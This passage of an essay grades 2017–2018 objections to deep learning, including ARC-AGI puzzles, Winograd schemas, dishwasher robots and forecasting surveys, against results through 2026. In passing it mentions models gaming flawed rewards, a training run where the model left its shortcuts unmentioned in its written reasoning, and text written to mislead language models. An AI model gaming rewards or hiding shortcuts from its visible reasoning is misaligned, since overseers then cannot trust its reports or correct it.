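The December figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Yi-Chia Chen's winning entry in the ARC-AGI-2 competition scored 91.25 per cent, against 24.03 per cent for the previous year's winner, and four teams passed 85 per cent. Leaked answers probably don't explain Chen's score. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) warns that one set of test puzzles may have leaked because companies' models had processed it, but Chen's system ran offline, and EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that the score came from hidden puzzles.

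The cost objection is much weaker now too. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22 on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard using four modest GPUs for twelve hours. A competition run has 240 puzzles, so the entry used an average of 12 GPU-minutes per puzzle. The o3 preview had used more than $20,000 of computing per puzzle to get a similar score on the easier version.

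### Puzzles without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests something closer to planning. The player has to press keys to find out what they do, work out what counts as winning, and apply what they learn to harder levels. When ARC Prize (2026) released it in March, people could solve all of it and the best AI systems scored 0.26 per cent.

Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the foundation's standard set-up and 99.9 per cent with an adapter for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. On 96 per cent of levels it used fewer moves than the median person. On the standard set-up, it scored 38.6 per cent for $48,090 at medium effort and 62.7 per cent for $26,098 at maximum effort, which cost less because it needed fewer moves.

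Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, objected that the higher score was due to the *harness*, the software that connects the model to the game. The model was the same in both cases, so the harness clearly matters. But the two harnesses differ in what they let the model remember. The standard harness keeps only the notes the model chooses to write. The other, an adapter, also preserves the model's earlier reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it gets long.

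OpenAI had found the same effect with an earlier model, and its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives an example. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. A person who forgot every thought after each move would also play badly, so the adapter's score is a reasonable measure of what the whole system can do. The standard score is better for comparing models from different companies.

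### Did deep learning do this?

Chollet's best defence is that the systems that passed these tests differ from the kind he described in 2017, a network that maps an input straight to an output. Current systems write out their reasoning, try several answers, run code and correct their mistakes, and most have been trained extensively with RL. Base models without these additions still did poorly on the original 2019 puzzles in early 2026. In his textbook, Chollet credits the change to *test-time adaptation*, his name for any method that searches or learns while working on the problem. Every top entry in the 2024 competition used it.

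He can also point to his companion essay, which predicted that deep learning would merge with *program synthesis*, the automatic search for a program that turns given inputs into given outputs. Frieder's entry does something very similar. Several agents write and test programs that might explain the example grids, and another agent inspects and revises the results. On the games, the system learns without changing any weights, only by saving notes on confirmed rules and rejected guesses, and scripts it can reuse.

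Older symbolic methods also still contribute. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built a solver with no neural network. It scored 13.33 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent per puzzle. Combined with the previous year's leading neural system, it reached 31.53 per cent on the competition leaderboard, better than either system alone.

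Parts of the 2017 essays are hard to reconcile with this defence. In the companion essay, Chollet wrote that his points applied to any form of machine learning, including reinforcement and self-supervised learning, and that the source of the labels and the form of the training loop were not fundamentally important. That makes it hard to argue that reinforcement learning supplied what deep learning lacked. He also expected researchers to build networks with loops, lists and sorting operations inside them, which he thought would be "far more tractable and useful than directly generating source code". Instead, ordinary transformers learned to write source code directly, and programs outside the network run it.

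The merger also needed fewer hand-built components than Chollet might have expected. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking and planning moves. This is close to the symbolic reasoning he wanted, but the model learned it through training.

Small networks also challenge the idea that deep learning needs dense examples. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from random weights in an hour and a half, using only about a thousand puzzles. A network with 7 million weights that won ARC Prize's 2025 paper award scored about 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, but only 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Chollet could reply that Vakde's network counts as adaptation because it trains during the test. Vakde also notes that every concept in the test puzzles appears in the training puzzles. Still, both networks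 learn by gradient descent from very few examples of each rule.

In 2025 Chollet thought that he had been right about deep learning and that the field had begun to move beyond it. He wrote that larger models had made no progress on the faults he listed in 2017, because they were still curves fitted to data. He thought ARC-AGI-2 would need something beyond the test-time methods of the day, and he expected interest in using neural networks to guide program search to grow over the next 10 to 20 years. He also wrote that program synthesis could so far produce only very short programs. This was true of the older search methods he had in mind, but language models were already writing much longer programs.

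The foundation now defines general AI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. It plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas rather than known ones. The foundation has said openly that each version is meant to find tasks that people can do and machines still cannot, so a new version does not contradict the old ones. A critic might still call this moving the goalposts, especially after AI systems solved long-open mathematical problems in 2026. Because each version is chosen to target current weaknesses, failing the latest one is weak evidence of how long the failure will last.

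### Scoring the claim both ways

The observation was right. In 2017 no deep learning system could turn a product description into a codebase, and networks were poor at sorting.

The claim was wrong as a forecast about capability. Systems built around deep networks now write large programs, repair real software and solve most of the puzzles that Chollet designed to expose their limits. He gave no date, but he claimed that no amount of data would help, which ruled out even slow progress.

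Chollet's claim does better as a forecast about a method. Nobody has shown that a network trained only on descriptions and finished code can produce a whole codebase in one go, without reasoning, testing or correcting its work. Codex went some way towards this by writing short programs after only next-token training. So even on this narrower reading, Chollet was wrong to put all programming out of reach, though he may have been right about large programs. He also foresaw that networks would become far more capable once they could use programs, even if he misjudged how this would happen.

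He claimed that human-level AI would require a move from direct mappings to reasoning and abstraction. That requirement still looks sensible, but meeting it took a much smaller departure from deep learning than he suggested in the essays.

Current systems have *bypassed* the difficulty with programming by working in steps and checking the results instead of relying on one learned mapping. The difficulty with long-term planning is *reduced*. Models now complete many tasks that take a person several days, but they fail on more than half of the freelance projects and still judge poorly which research is worth doing.

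## Two dated predictions: Winograd schemas and the dishwasher robot

Chollet gave no date by which his claims could be proved wrong, and the other critics gave almost none. At about the same time, two AI researchers committed to a date because an audience member at a conference pressed them for one.

The questioner was Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who has long warned about advanced AI. His essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* describes a panel of famous researchers, most of whom agreed that general AI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive feat that they felt sure nobody could achieve within two years. After a silence, two panellists answered. One answer was "A robot puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them". The other was about Winograd schemas, a reading test on which systems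 had recently scored "in the 50, 60% range". The panellist said they would not reach "80, 90%" within two years, whatever techniques people used.

This account comes from one participant, Yudkowsky, who told the story to support his argument that confident talk of distant AI was not based on a worked-out model. His description of the replies as tentative is an impression. He names neither the conference nor its date. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) linked to the essay as a new post, and he wrote in the essay that the Winograd prediction had one year left. The panel therefore probably met around the turn of 2016–17, and the two-year period ended around the end of 2018.

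### What a Winograd schema tests

A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, and the difference changes what a pronoun refers to. An invented example is "Anna lent Ruth an umbrella because she had two" and "Anna lent Ruth an umbrella because she had none". "She" is Anna in the first sentence and Ruth in the second. Grammar allows either reading of each sentence, so to choose, a reader needs to know that people lend things they can spare to people who lack them.

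*A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (Kocijan, Lukasiewicz and colleagues, 2020) explains that researchers introduced the test as an alternative to the Turing test, hoping it would require a deep understanding of the situation in the text. Pairing the sentences also blocks some simple tricks, such as always picking the first name, which gets exactly half the answers right.

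Since guessing scores 50 per cent, the raw scores make weak systems look better than they are. If a system knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest,

score = *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, so *k* = 2 × score − 1

A system that could work out a fifth of the answers and guessed the rest would score 60 per cent on average. It would score 80 per cent if it could work out three-fifths, and 90 per cent if it could work out four-fifths.

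### How the scores moved

The winner of the first public Winograd contest, in July 2016, scored 58 per cent, so the panellist was right about the state of the art. According to Yudkowsky, a breakthrough followed within months of the panel, and a colleague of his found a paper from about that time with a score of up to 70 per cent. But researchers used different selections of questions in those years, and progress on the standard set of 273 was slower. Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le of Google reached 63.7 per cent on it in June 2018 by using language models to calculate which reading of each sentence was more probable. OpenAI's GPT-2 reached 70.7 per cent in February 2019.

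| Date | System | Score | Share known, if it guessed the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2016 | Contest winner | 58% | 16% |
| June 2018 | Trinh and Le's language models | 63.7% | 27% |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | 70.7% | 41% |
| July 2019 | Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 90.1% | 80% |

The prediction was therefore strictly correct. At the deadline the best scores were still no higher than around 70 per cent, but about half a year later a system passed both 80 and 90 per cent.

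That system was RoBERTa, a pretrained language model from Facebook. The original test was far too small to train on, but *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced about 44,000 new questions, written by paid online workers. Fine-tuning on these taught RoBERTa the form of the task, and it then did well on the original questions too.

WinoGrande was also meant to be a harder test. It used an algorithm to remove questions that simple programs could answer from word associations. People scored 94 per cent on the remaining questions, and the best model scored 79.1 per cent. That gap soon narrowed as well, and by January 2022 the top score on the public leaderboard was 91.2 per cent.

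### Did the winners have common sense?

Kocijan, Ernest Davis, Gary Marcus and others argued in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) that systems had beaten the test without acquiring common sense. They also pointed out that many WinoGrande questions are not true Winograd schemas. An invented example of a question that falls short is "The knife would not cut the bread because it was stale". "Stale" goes with bread so often that a program could tell what "it" refers to without any idea of what knives do.

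Marcus had a stake in this conclusion, since he had been saying for years that language models lacked understanding. But later evidence partly supports it. *WinoWhat* (2025) reworded every question in WinoGrande's validation set and found that all the models it tested did significantly worse on the new wording. Memorised questions explained little of the drop. A reader who understood the sentences should have been able to answer either version, so the original scores probably overstated what the models understood. The models tested were mostly mid-sized and are now old, so the result is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

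A test of everyday situations is more informative about current models than another pronoun test. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) gave five recent Claude models six such situations, first as written descriptions and then through the controls of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written versions, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling the robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations.

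The researchers chose situations likely to expose failures, so these are not everyday rates, and the test measures safe behaviour as well as common sense. Even so, the same models handled the same situations when they were described in words. Models can now largely apply the common sense needed for a Winograd schema in text, but they may fail to apply it when they have to interpret a scene from a camera.

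### Has a robot emptied the dishwasher?

The other prediction is about unloading a dishwasher. Many robot demonstrations show loading, which is a different task because the robot has to fit each dish into a rack rather than find the right shelf for it.

The best survey of the evidence is *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, February 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI. It covers robots that act without human control. The most complete dishwasher demonstration the survey found was by Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots. Figure's robot moved glasses, bowls and plates between the sink, the dishwasher and the cabinets, added detergent and started a wash. It was about 40 per cent slower than a person and did not handle small cutlery.

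| Company | Kitchen work shown by February 2026 | In a new kitchen? |
|---|---|---|
| Figure | Unloading, loading and starting a dishwasher | Not shown |
| Sunday | Handling cutlery | Claimed for unseen houses |
| Skild AI | Loading a dishwasher | Not reported |
| Loki Robotics | Some dishwasher loading | Deployed on campuses and in offices, with little public data |
| Physical Intelligence | Wiping counters, cleaning a pan, putting things away | Claimed for some tasks, but not the pan |

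The survey gives no success rate for any of these dishwasher demonstrations. A video shows that a robot did something once, perhaps after many attempts, in a kitchen the company may have used for training. A familiar kitchen with different dishes or a nearly full dishwasher may be a harder test than a new kitchen, and Rivière and Denain say nobody has tried Physical Intelligence's robots under those conditions.

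Remote control is a further complication, because a person wearing a headset can steer a robot through a chore, which demonstrates the robot's hands but not its software. Rivière and Denain doubt that 1X's home robot Neo was acting by itself when it watered plants. Loki's robots worked eight-hour shifts but needed a remote operator for many unusual cases.

Remote operation also has a legitimate use in training. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of household challenges explains that a person steers the robot through a task hundreds of times, and a model then learns from the recordings. He had expected turning a key or spreading peanut butter to require a sense of touch. Within months, Physical Intelligence's robots did both using only cameras, and he admits that he "wildly underestimated" such robots. But the company's average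 success rate on his challenges was only about 52 per cent.

Companies have published better figures for other chores. Physical Intelligence reports 95 per cent success at folding T-shirts and shorts and 75 per cent for harder items such as jeans. A DYNA Robotics robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4 per cent success rate and no human help, though napkins are all alike and don't break.

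### Robots in November 2026

Google DeepMind's latest robot model turns camera images and an instruction into movements. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced it as the company's most capable model of this kind. Its developers tested it on more than 200 real tasks. *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 智东西, reports that the success rate for taking down a hanging cup and putting it on a table rose from 29 to 75 per cent. The rate rose from 0 to 52 per cent for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan and from 0 to 93 per cent for closing a toolbox.

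The cup task is the closest of these to emptying a dishwasher. If a full machine holds 30 items and each attempt succeeds or fails independently, a robot that succeeds on 75 per cent of items would almost never clear the machine without a failure. At 96 per cent per item it would do so 29 per cent of the time, at 99 per cent 74 per cent of the time, and at 99.9 per cent 97 per cent of the time. Many failures would be harmless, such as a missed grip that the robot can try again, so these figures overstate the risk of breakage. Even so, a robot can score well on single objects and still be far from reliably finishing the chore.

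The same model helped a humanoid robot reach 96 per cent on car production lines at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany. The robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), another Chinese report, notes that this was a proof of concept and that Google did not disclose the number of trials or how long each task took. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that commercial robots already do simpler warehouse work, picking or unloading goods, with over 99 per cent reliability in buildings that companies can arrange to suit the robot.

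General language models can control robots too, but very unevenly. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave such models a simulated humanoid and ten tasks. Each model had five practice attempts per task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It was then tested in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and layouts. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, and it succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a moving cart. The dishwasher task involved putting a single dish in the rack, and all the models together got the dish there in only five of 90 attempts. No model got all the laundry into the washing machine.

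RoboColiseum, another simulated test, showed a similar pattern. Four leading general models beat specialised robot software at following instructions and understanding space, but all four did worse at jobs such as opening doors and pouring, according to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. In one case, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly until it was instructed to use the handles. However, Bhamidipaty and colleagues cite two 2026 studies in which OpenAI's Astra beat the best specialised models at handling objects.

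### Why the reading test fell first

Data is probably the main reason. People had already written the text that taught models like RoBERTa how words and situations go together, and it cost little to collect. No comparable stock of recorded hand movements exists. Physical Intelligence trained one of its tidying models on data from around 104 homes, which took a lot of work to collect but covers a tiny fraction of the world's kitchens. Reinforcement learning could produce more data, but it needs many attempts, and a real robot makes them slowly and can break things.

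The tasks also differ in how much error they allow. A Winograd question has two possible answers, and a wrong one affects nothing else. A robot has to choose a grip, a force and a path for every dish, and a small early slip can ruin what follows. Rivière and Denain make the same comparison within robotics, noting that a robot can be 10 centimetres off when it crosses a room, but not when it picks up a glass. The simulated humanoid's results fit this, since it walked to its goal every time but could hardly load a plate.

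A language model's knowledge helps a robot decide what to do more than it helps the robot move. Anthropic found in July 2026 that language models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that had already learned to move. By February 2026, Rivière and Denain report, the leading robotics companies had adopted pretraining for movement as well. The Toyota Research Institute compared a pretrained model with models trained for single tasks in 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated trials, and the pretrained model did at least as well on nearly all of them. Robotics may therefore be going through the change that language processing went through before 2019, but with much less data.

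### Scoring the two predictions

Both forecasts were correct, the Winograd one with about six months to spare and the dishwasher one with about seven years. Anyone who took the Winograd forecast to mean that 90 per cent was a distant goal would have been badly wrong. The panellist who made the dishwasher forecast also did better than many people who predicted household robots. Bhamidipaty and colleagues quote a Wall Street analyst who said in 1983 that the real market was ten years away, and a South Korean minister who said in 2005 that every household in the country would have a robot by 2020.

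In Yudkowsky's account, neither panellist says that general AI had to wait for these feats, so there is no such claim to score. The designers of the Winograd test came closer to making one, because they expected that a system that passed would understand what it read. RoBERTa passed in 2019, but it could not hold a conversation.

The Winograd test is *solved*, and the dishwasher difficulty is *reduced*. Figure's robot had done the chore in the literal sense by February 2026, nine years after the panel, though without the small cutlery. Most householders would want a robot that can empty an unfamiliar machine day after day without breaking anything, and no company has published figures showing that its robot can do this.

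## What the eight cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares the eight objections. Most covered several difficulties that fared differently, so each row has more than one verdict. "None" means the critic made no claim of that kind.

| Objection | Observation | Forecast | Blocking claim | Verdict | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks forget old tasks (Hadsell) | Right | None | Wrong about range of skills, open for learning after release | *Bypassed* for holding many skills, *standing* for learning them one after another | Developers shuffled the training data |
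| One network cannot learn several tasks at once (Hadsell) | Mostly right | None | Fair requirement, soon met | *Solved* for Atari, *reduced* for general models | Rescaled rewards, larger networks, distillation |
| Learning needs too much data (Lawrence, Irpan, Marcus) | Right | Lawrence right only if pretraining counts as his invention | None | *Reduced* for Atari, *bypassed* for new language tasks, *standing* for training from scratch | Pretraining, more computation per example |
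| Training is unstable and tuned by hand (Irpan) | Right | Held up | None | *Reduced* for tuning, *standing* for sensitivity to the seed | Settings that carry over, sturdier algorithms, agents that tune |
| Rewards are hand-written and easily gamed (Irpan) | Right | Held up | None | *Bypassed* for writing rewards, *solved* for *Montezuma's Revenge*, *bypassed* for exploration from a pretrained start, *standing* for gaming | Rewards learned from people, automatic checks, pretraining |
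| Networks cannot apply rules to new combinations (Marcus) | Right | Wrong on a strict reading, partly right on a loose one | Mostly wrong | *Solved* for "jump", *bypassed* for longer commands, *standing* for long unaided calculation | Varied training data, working in steps, running programs |
| Deep learning cannot program, reason or plan (Chollet) | Right | Wrong about capability, partly right about method | Fair requirement, met with less change than he expected | *Bypassed* for programming, *reduced* for planning | Written reasoning, RL, tools |
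| Winograd schemas and the dishwasher (two panellists) | Right | Both right | None | *Solved* for Winograd schemas, *reduced* for the dishwasher | Pretraining, first for text and later for movement |

The critics described the systems of their day correctly in all eight cases, except that Hadsell overlooked a network her own group had built. A list like this was unlikely to contain many false observations, because most of the critics worked with the systems and objections to nonexistent faults would soon have dropped out of the discussion.

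Six of the objections came with a forecast. Irpan's and the panellists' forecasts held up, but Irpan had hedged his, and the panellists' covered only two years. Chollet's was the boldest and did worst. Six forecasts are too few to prove much, and a cautious forecast is more likely to come true than a bold one even if its author understands the subject no better.

Four of the eight objections claimed that a fault in neural networks would block progress, but none of the faults they named stopped networks from gaining the broad abilities in dispute. The requirements behind these claims were often sensible, since a general AI presumably does have to learn many tasks and to reason. Marcus and Chollet were wrong mainly about how far researchers would have to depart from deep learning to meet those requirements.

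Of the 20 difficulties, four were solved, five were reduced, six were bypassed and five still stand. Dividing the objections differently would change these counts, but probably no single verdict would dominate. The four solved difficulties are all narrow tests with a score: Atari, *Montezuma's Revenge*, the "jump" commands and Winograd schemas. This follows partly from the definition of "solved", which requires a system to pass the original test, so a difficulty without a test could not qualify. The five standing difficulties belong to five different objections, so most of the objections are still partly true.

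### Why the difficulties shrank

The most popular explanation is more computing power and data. It fits translation well, because interference between languages disappeared in larger models trained on the same data. It fits reward gaming worst, because training language models longer against a flawed reward eventually made their answers worse. It also fits Chollet's grid puzzles poorly, because base models' scores hardly rose even as the models grew enormously.

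The switch from one network per task to one pretrained model explains more of the cases in the table. It explains why forgetting did not keep models from handling many tasks, why a new language task needs so few examples, and why RL can now learn from rewards that an untrained network would never have earned. It fits task interference poorly, because networks that started from random weights overcame that problem on Atari in 2018, before large pretrained models existed. Sharing one network among many tasks is also what causes interference.

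New training methods clearly mattered for tuning and for rewards, which developers now learn from people's choices. But they don't explain the progress on forgetting well, because general models gained their range of skills mostly without the methods researchers had designed to prevent it. In Hu and colleagues' robot training, adding one of these methods lowered the success rate.

The remaining explanation is that some tests measured less than people thought. This fits Winograd schemas best, since RoBERTa passed them and still could not hold a conversation. Programming fits worst, because although benchmarks can overstate a model's ability, a compiler written by a model is useful if it can build the Linux kernel.

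The changed set-up therefore explains the most, but progress also required more computing power. Nobody could have pretrained a network on trillions of tokens with the hardware of 2016, and developers would have gained little from faster hardware if they had kept training a separate network for every game. No experiment has separated the two effects, so any division of the credit is partly guesswork.

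### Three more objections

Three other well-known objections from the same years provide a rough check on whether the eight are a flattering selection.

*Networks are opaque.* The third problem The Verge listed was that nobody could see why a network gave the answer it did, and Marcus raised the same concern. Both were right, and neither made a forecast. Researchers can now trace some of the internal patterns behind an answer, and reasoning models write out their working. But that working can be misleading, as in Google's training run where the model left more of its shortcuts unmentioned. The difficulty is *standing*. It has not stopped models from becoming more capable, though the critics who raised it were mostly worried about trust.

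*Adversarial examples fool them.* An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a network get it wrong. Marcus was right that networks had this weakness. Defences have made such attacks harder but have not ended them, and language models have a related weakness to text written to mislead them, which can change what they do. This difficulty is also *standing*. It limits where people can safely rely on a network, but it did not prevent networks from acquiring a wide range of skills.

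*Machine learning systems cannot handle causation.* In 2018 Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his mathematics of cause and effect, distinguished three levels of reasoning: noticing that things go together, predicting the result of an action, and working out what would have happened otherwise. He placed machine learning at the lowest level and argued that human-level reasoning needs a model of causes. Suppose a hospital gives a drug to 80 severe and 20 mild cases, and leaves 20 severe and 80 mild cases untreated. The drug raises survival from 40 to 50 per cent in severe cases and from 80 to 90 per cent in mild ones. Overall, 58 per cent of treated patients survive and 72 per cent of untreated ones, so the drug looks harmful. If the records omit severity, adding more of them will not correct the mistake. Pearl's mathematics still holds, but systems have largely bypassed the difficulty,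 because language models learn from text in which people explain causes, and agents can run experiments. His claim that machine learning cannot reach human-level reasoning without a model of causes remains open, because systems may have acquired something like one through training. If so, he was right that it is required.

With these three added, the critics' observations are right in all 11 cases. Of the 23 difficulties, seven still stand, seven were bypassed, four were solved and five were reduced. The numbers solved and reduced have not changed, but the share still standing has risen from a quarter to nearly a third. The original list therefore somewhat overstated the engineers' success, although the three additions are not a random sample either, because they were chosen for being well known.

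### Irpan's moving dates

Irpan's 2018 essay put no date on general AI, but he has published his estimates elsewhere. He defines general AI as a system that matches or exceeds people at 95 per cent or more of economically valuable work. Irpan (2024) compares his current and earlier views, including how much of the progress he credits to computing power rather than better algorithms.

| Forecast made | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by | Share of progress from computing power |
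|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2045 | 2050 | 2070 | 50% |
| August 2020 | 2035 | 2045 | 2070 | 65% |
| January 2024 | 2028 | 2045 | 2070 | 80% |

The 10 per cent date moved 17 years earlier, but the 50 per cent date moved only five. The 2015 forecast was oddly confident, since it put 40 per cent of the probability between 2045 and 2050. The forecaster understood the faults of reinforcement learning unusually well, but he still left too little room for surprise. He explains the uneven shift by saying that general AI will not take long if scaling keeps working, but will take a good while if it stops.

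In 2020 he thought that getting a next-word predictor to act with intent would be far harder than it sounded, but fine-tuning on examples of instructions turned out to be nearly enough. He says he was right that something important was happening at scale, but overestimated how many new ideas it would take to exploit it.

The 2020 forecast also included an exercise he called "trying hard to say no", in which he assumed that general AI was possible soon and wrote the most plausible story of how it would arrive. In his story, a useful application built on a large model earned enough to pay for bigger models, and research narrowed to the few methods that improved with scale. He judged this unlikely because so many things had to go right. He writes that all of it had happened by 2024. His story was a good description of the future, but he had given it too low a probability.

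### The 2016 survey

A much larger set of dated forecasts comes from a survey in May and June 2016. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) asked researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences when 32 milestones would become feasible, and 352 of them (21 per cent) replied. They expected 20 of the milestones to be feasible within ten years, a period that ended in mid-2026.

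The table lists eight of the milestones, each with the date by which the respondents thought success was as likely as not. The outcomes up to 2023 follow Alexander's grading in *Through a Glass Darkly*.

| Milestone | Even chance by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best people at the game Angry Birds | Mid-2019 | Still not achieved in 2023 |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | Early 2020 | 2019 |
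| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | Early 2022 | No clear success by late 2026 |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 | 2021 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | Early 2026 | 2023 |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km on two legs | 2028 | Faster pace over a longer race, April 2026 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | Perfect scores in a comparable contest, July 2026 |
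| Routinely find and prove theorems fit for top journals | Late 2059 | Proofs of long-open problems in 2026 |

The running result came suddenly. In 2025, 21 humanoid robots started a half-marathon in Beijing and only six finished (Mukherjee, *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans*, 2026). A year later, a robot called Flash won in 50 minutes 26 seconds while steering itself, against a human record of 57:20 (China Today, *Showcasing Chinese technological speed*, 2026). At that pace, 5 kilometres takes just under 12 minutes, faster than anyone has run it. By August, another humanoid had run 100 metres in 8.86 seconds (ABC News, *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record*, 2026).

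Robots have made less progress at handling objects than at running. According to ScienceBlog's summary of a 2026 annual report on AI, they succeed roughly 12 per cent of the time on real household tasks such as folding laundry. The respondents had expected robots to be able to fold laundry six years before they could run.

The forecasts were furthest off on mathematics. Several AI systems got full marks in July 2026 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, according to *hurtling through 2026* (2026), whereas the Putnam is a contest for university students. The research milestone also requires a system to think of the theorems itself, so proofs of known problems meet only part of it. Those proofs still arrived more than 30 years before the date forecast for the full milestone.

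A year before Chollet's essay, the typical survey respondent expected AI to write simple sorting programs in Python by 2024. Such programs are far smaller than the codebases Chollet had in mind, but the survey suggests that his pessimism about code was not simply the general opinion of the field.

Levermore (2023) scored all 32 milestones in early 2023. He estimated that the respondents had expected about nine to have happened by then, and judged that ten had. Their Brier score was 0.21. A Brier score is the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. If the respondents had expected everything to take one and a half times as long, they would have scored about 0.27.

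AI reached nine of the 32 milestones, or 28 per cent, and a forecaster who gave every milestone a 28 per cent chance would also have scored 0.22. The respondents were therefore good at estimating how many milestones AI would reach, but much worse at predicting which ones. Levermore found that AI had progressed faster than they expected in text and coding, and slower in games and robotics.

Even their success with the total may be partly luck. The same team repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, and Alexander counts nine milestones that happened earlier than the new respondents expected and none that happened later. Some had already happened before the survey, such as winning at poker, which AI did in 2019 but respondents forecast for 2027. ChatGPT met five others within about three months of the survey, though respondents had expected them to take four to ten years. Alexander suspects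 that people were expressing how hard a task felt, answering "about six years" for a medium one regardless of when they were asked.

His suspicion is plausible, because the answers in 2016 also depended heavily on the wording. Respondents gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years, but when the question asked about every occupation instead of every task, the answer was 122 years. The essay forecast also depends on the wording. Alexander admires its accuracy because the direct question produced 2023, but Grace and colleagues averaged two versions of the question and got early 2026.

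*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a follow-up survey from 2019 with only about 40 to 50 respondents, found that forecasts for near-term milestones had moved earlier while those for human-level AI had hardly changed. Researchers were apparently slow to apply evidence about particular tasks to their views on AI as a whole.

Grading is also a problem. Levermore and Alexander both marked the milestone of beating professional testers at all Atari games as unmet, although Agent57 had beaten the human benchmark on the standard 57 games in 2020. The word "all" may explain the difference, since there were hundreds of Atari games.

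### Brooks's scorecard

On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a founder of the company that makes Roomba vacuum cleaners, published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel. He promised to score them every January until 2050. Most were that something would not happen before a given year, and some were that it would happen by a given year. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), he concluded that they had held up well and had been, if anything, a little too optimistic. By July he had scored every prediction dated before 2030, which left 19 open (Brooks, 2026, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*).

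Many of his correct predictions are about how slowly technology spreads. He said driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. Waymo, the market leader, served five major cities in 2025 and aimed for ten in 2026. He also said no robot before 2028 would help elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed. He knows of no robot that can reliably help with even one of them.

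He predicted that a widely accepted "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, from work already published. He counts large language models as a success for this prediction, since they became famous in 2023 and rest on the transformer paper of 2017. This is generous, because he admits he had no idea it would be language models, and because they are deep networks and so hardly beyond deep learning.

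He also concedes that some of his predictions were wrong. He expected companies to deploy a conversational agent with long-term context by 2025, and now says he was too optimistic because language models still lack a memory they can update. The lack of such a memory is the part of Hadsell's objection that still holds.

The form of Brooks's predictions makes his record look better than it is. He dated one robot to "no earlier than 2028", so he will be right if it arrives in 2029, in 2090 or never, and wrong only if it arrives before 2028. He now calls his predictions about people on Mars wildly optimistic, yet he expects to score them as "not wrong" when their dates come. He still ran some risk of being wrong, since many people in 2018 thought him too gloomy, but his dates test only whether he was too pessimistic and give little indication of how far off the real date is.

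His undated remarks are harder to credit. Brooks (2017) wrote that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming course, and used this to argue that AI was a long way from writing better AI systems than people do. The observation was fair in 2017, but within about four years Codex was writing short programs from descriptions. He was better at predicting how fast robots would enter homes and streets, which he had followed professionally for decades, than at judging how far programs were from understanding code.

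### What makes an objection scorable

Scepticism can be hard to turn into a forecast, as in a 2018 argument on an online forum, under a summary of the critiques by Pearl, Marcus, Irpan, and Lake and Baroni. One participant thought that larger networks trained with RL might lead to human-level AI. A sceptic replied that deep learning is a form of regression, which fits a curve to data, and that causal inference is a different kind of problem. When the first participant asked for a particular task that these methods could not do, the sceptic answered with a category, "anything that's not a regression problem", and added that if a larger system used deep learning, deep learning should not get all the credit.

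With that answer, no result could have counted against him, because he could credit any success to the system's other parts. The scores for Marcus and Chollet have the same problem, since they depend on whether a language model that runs programs still counts as deep learning.

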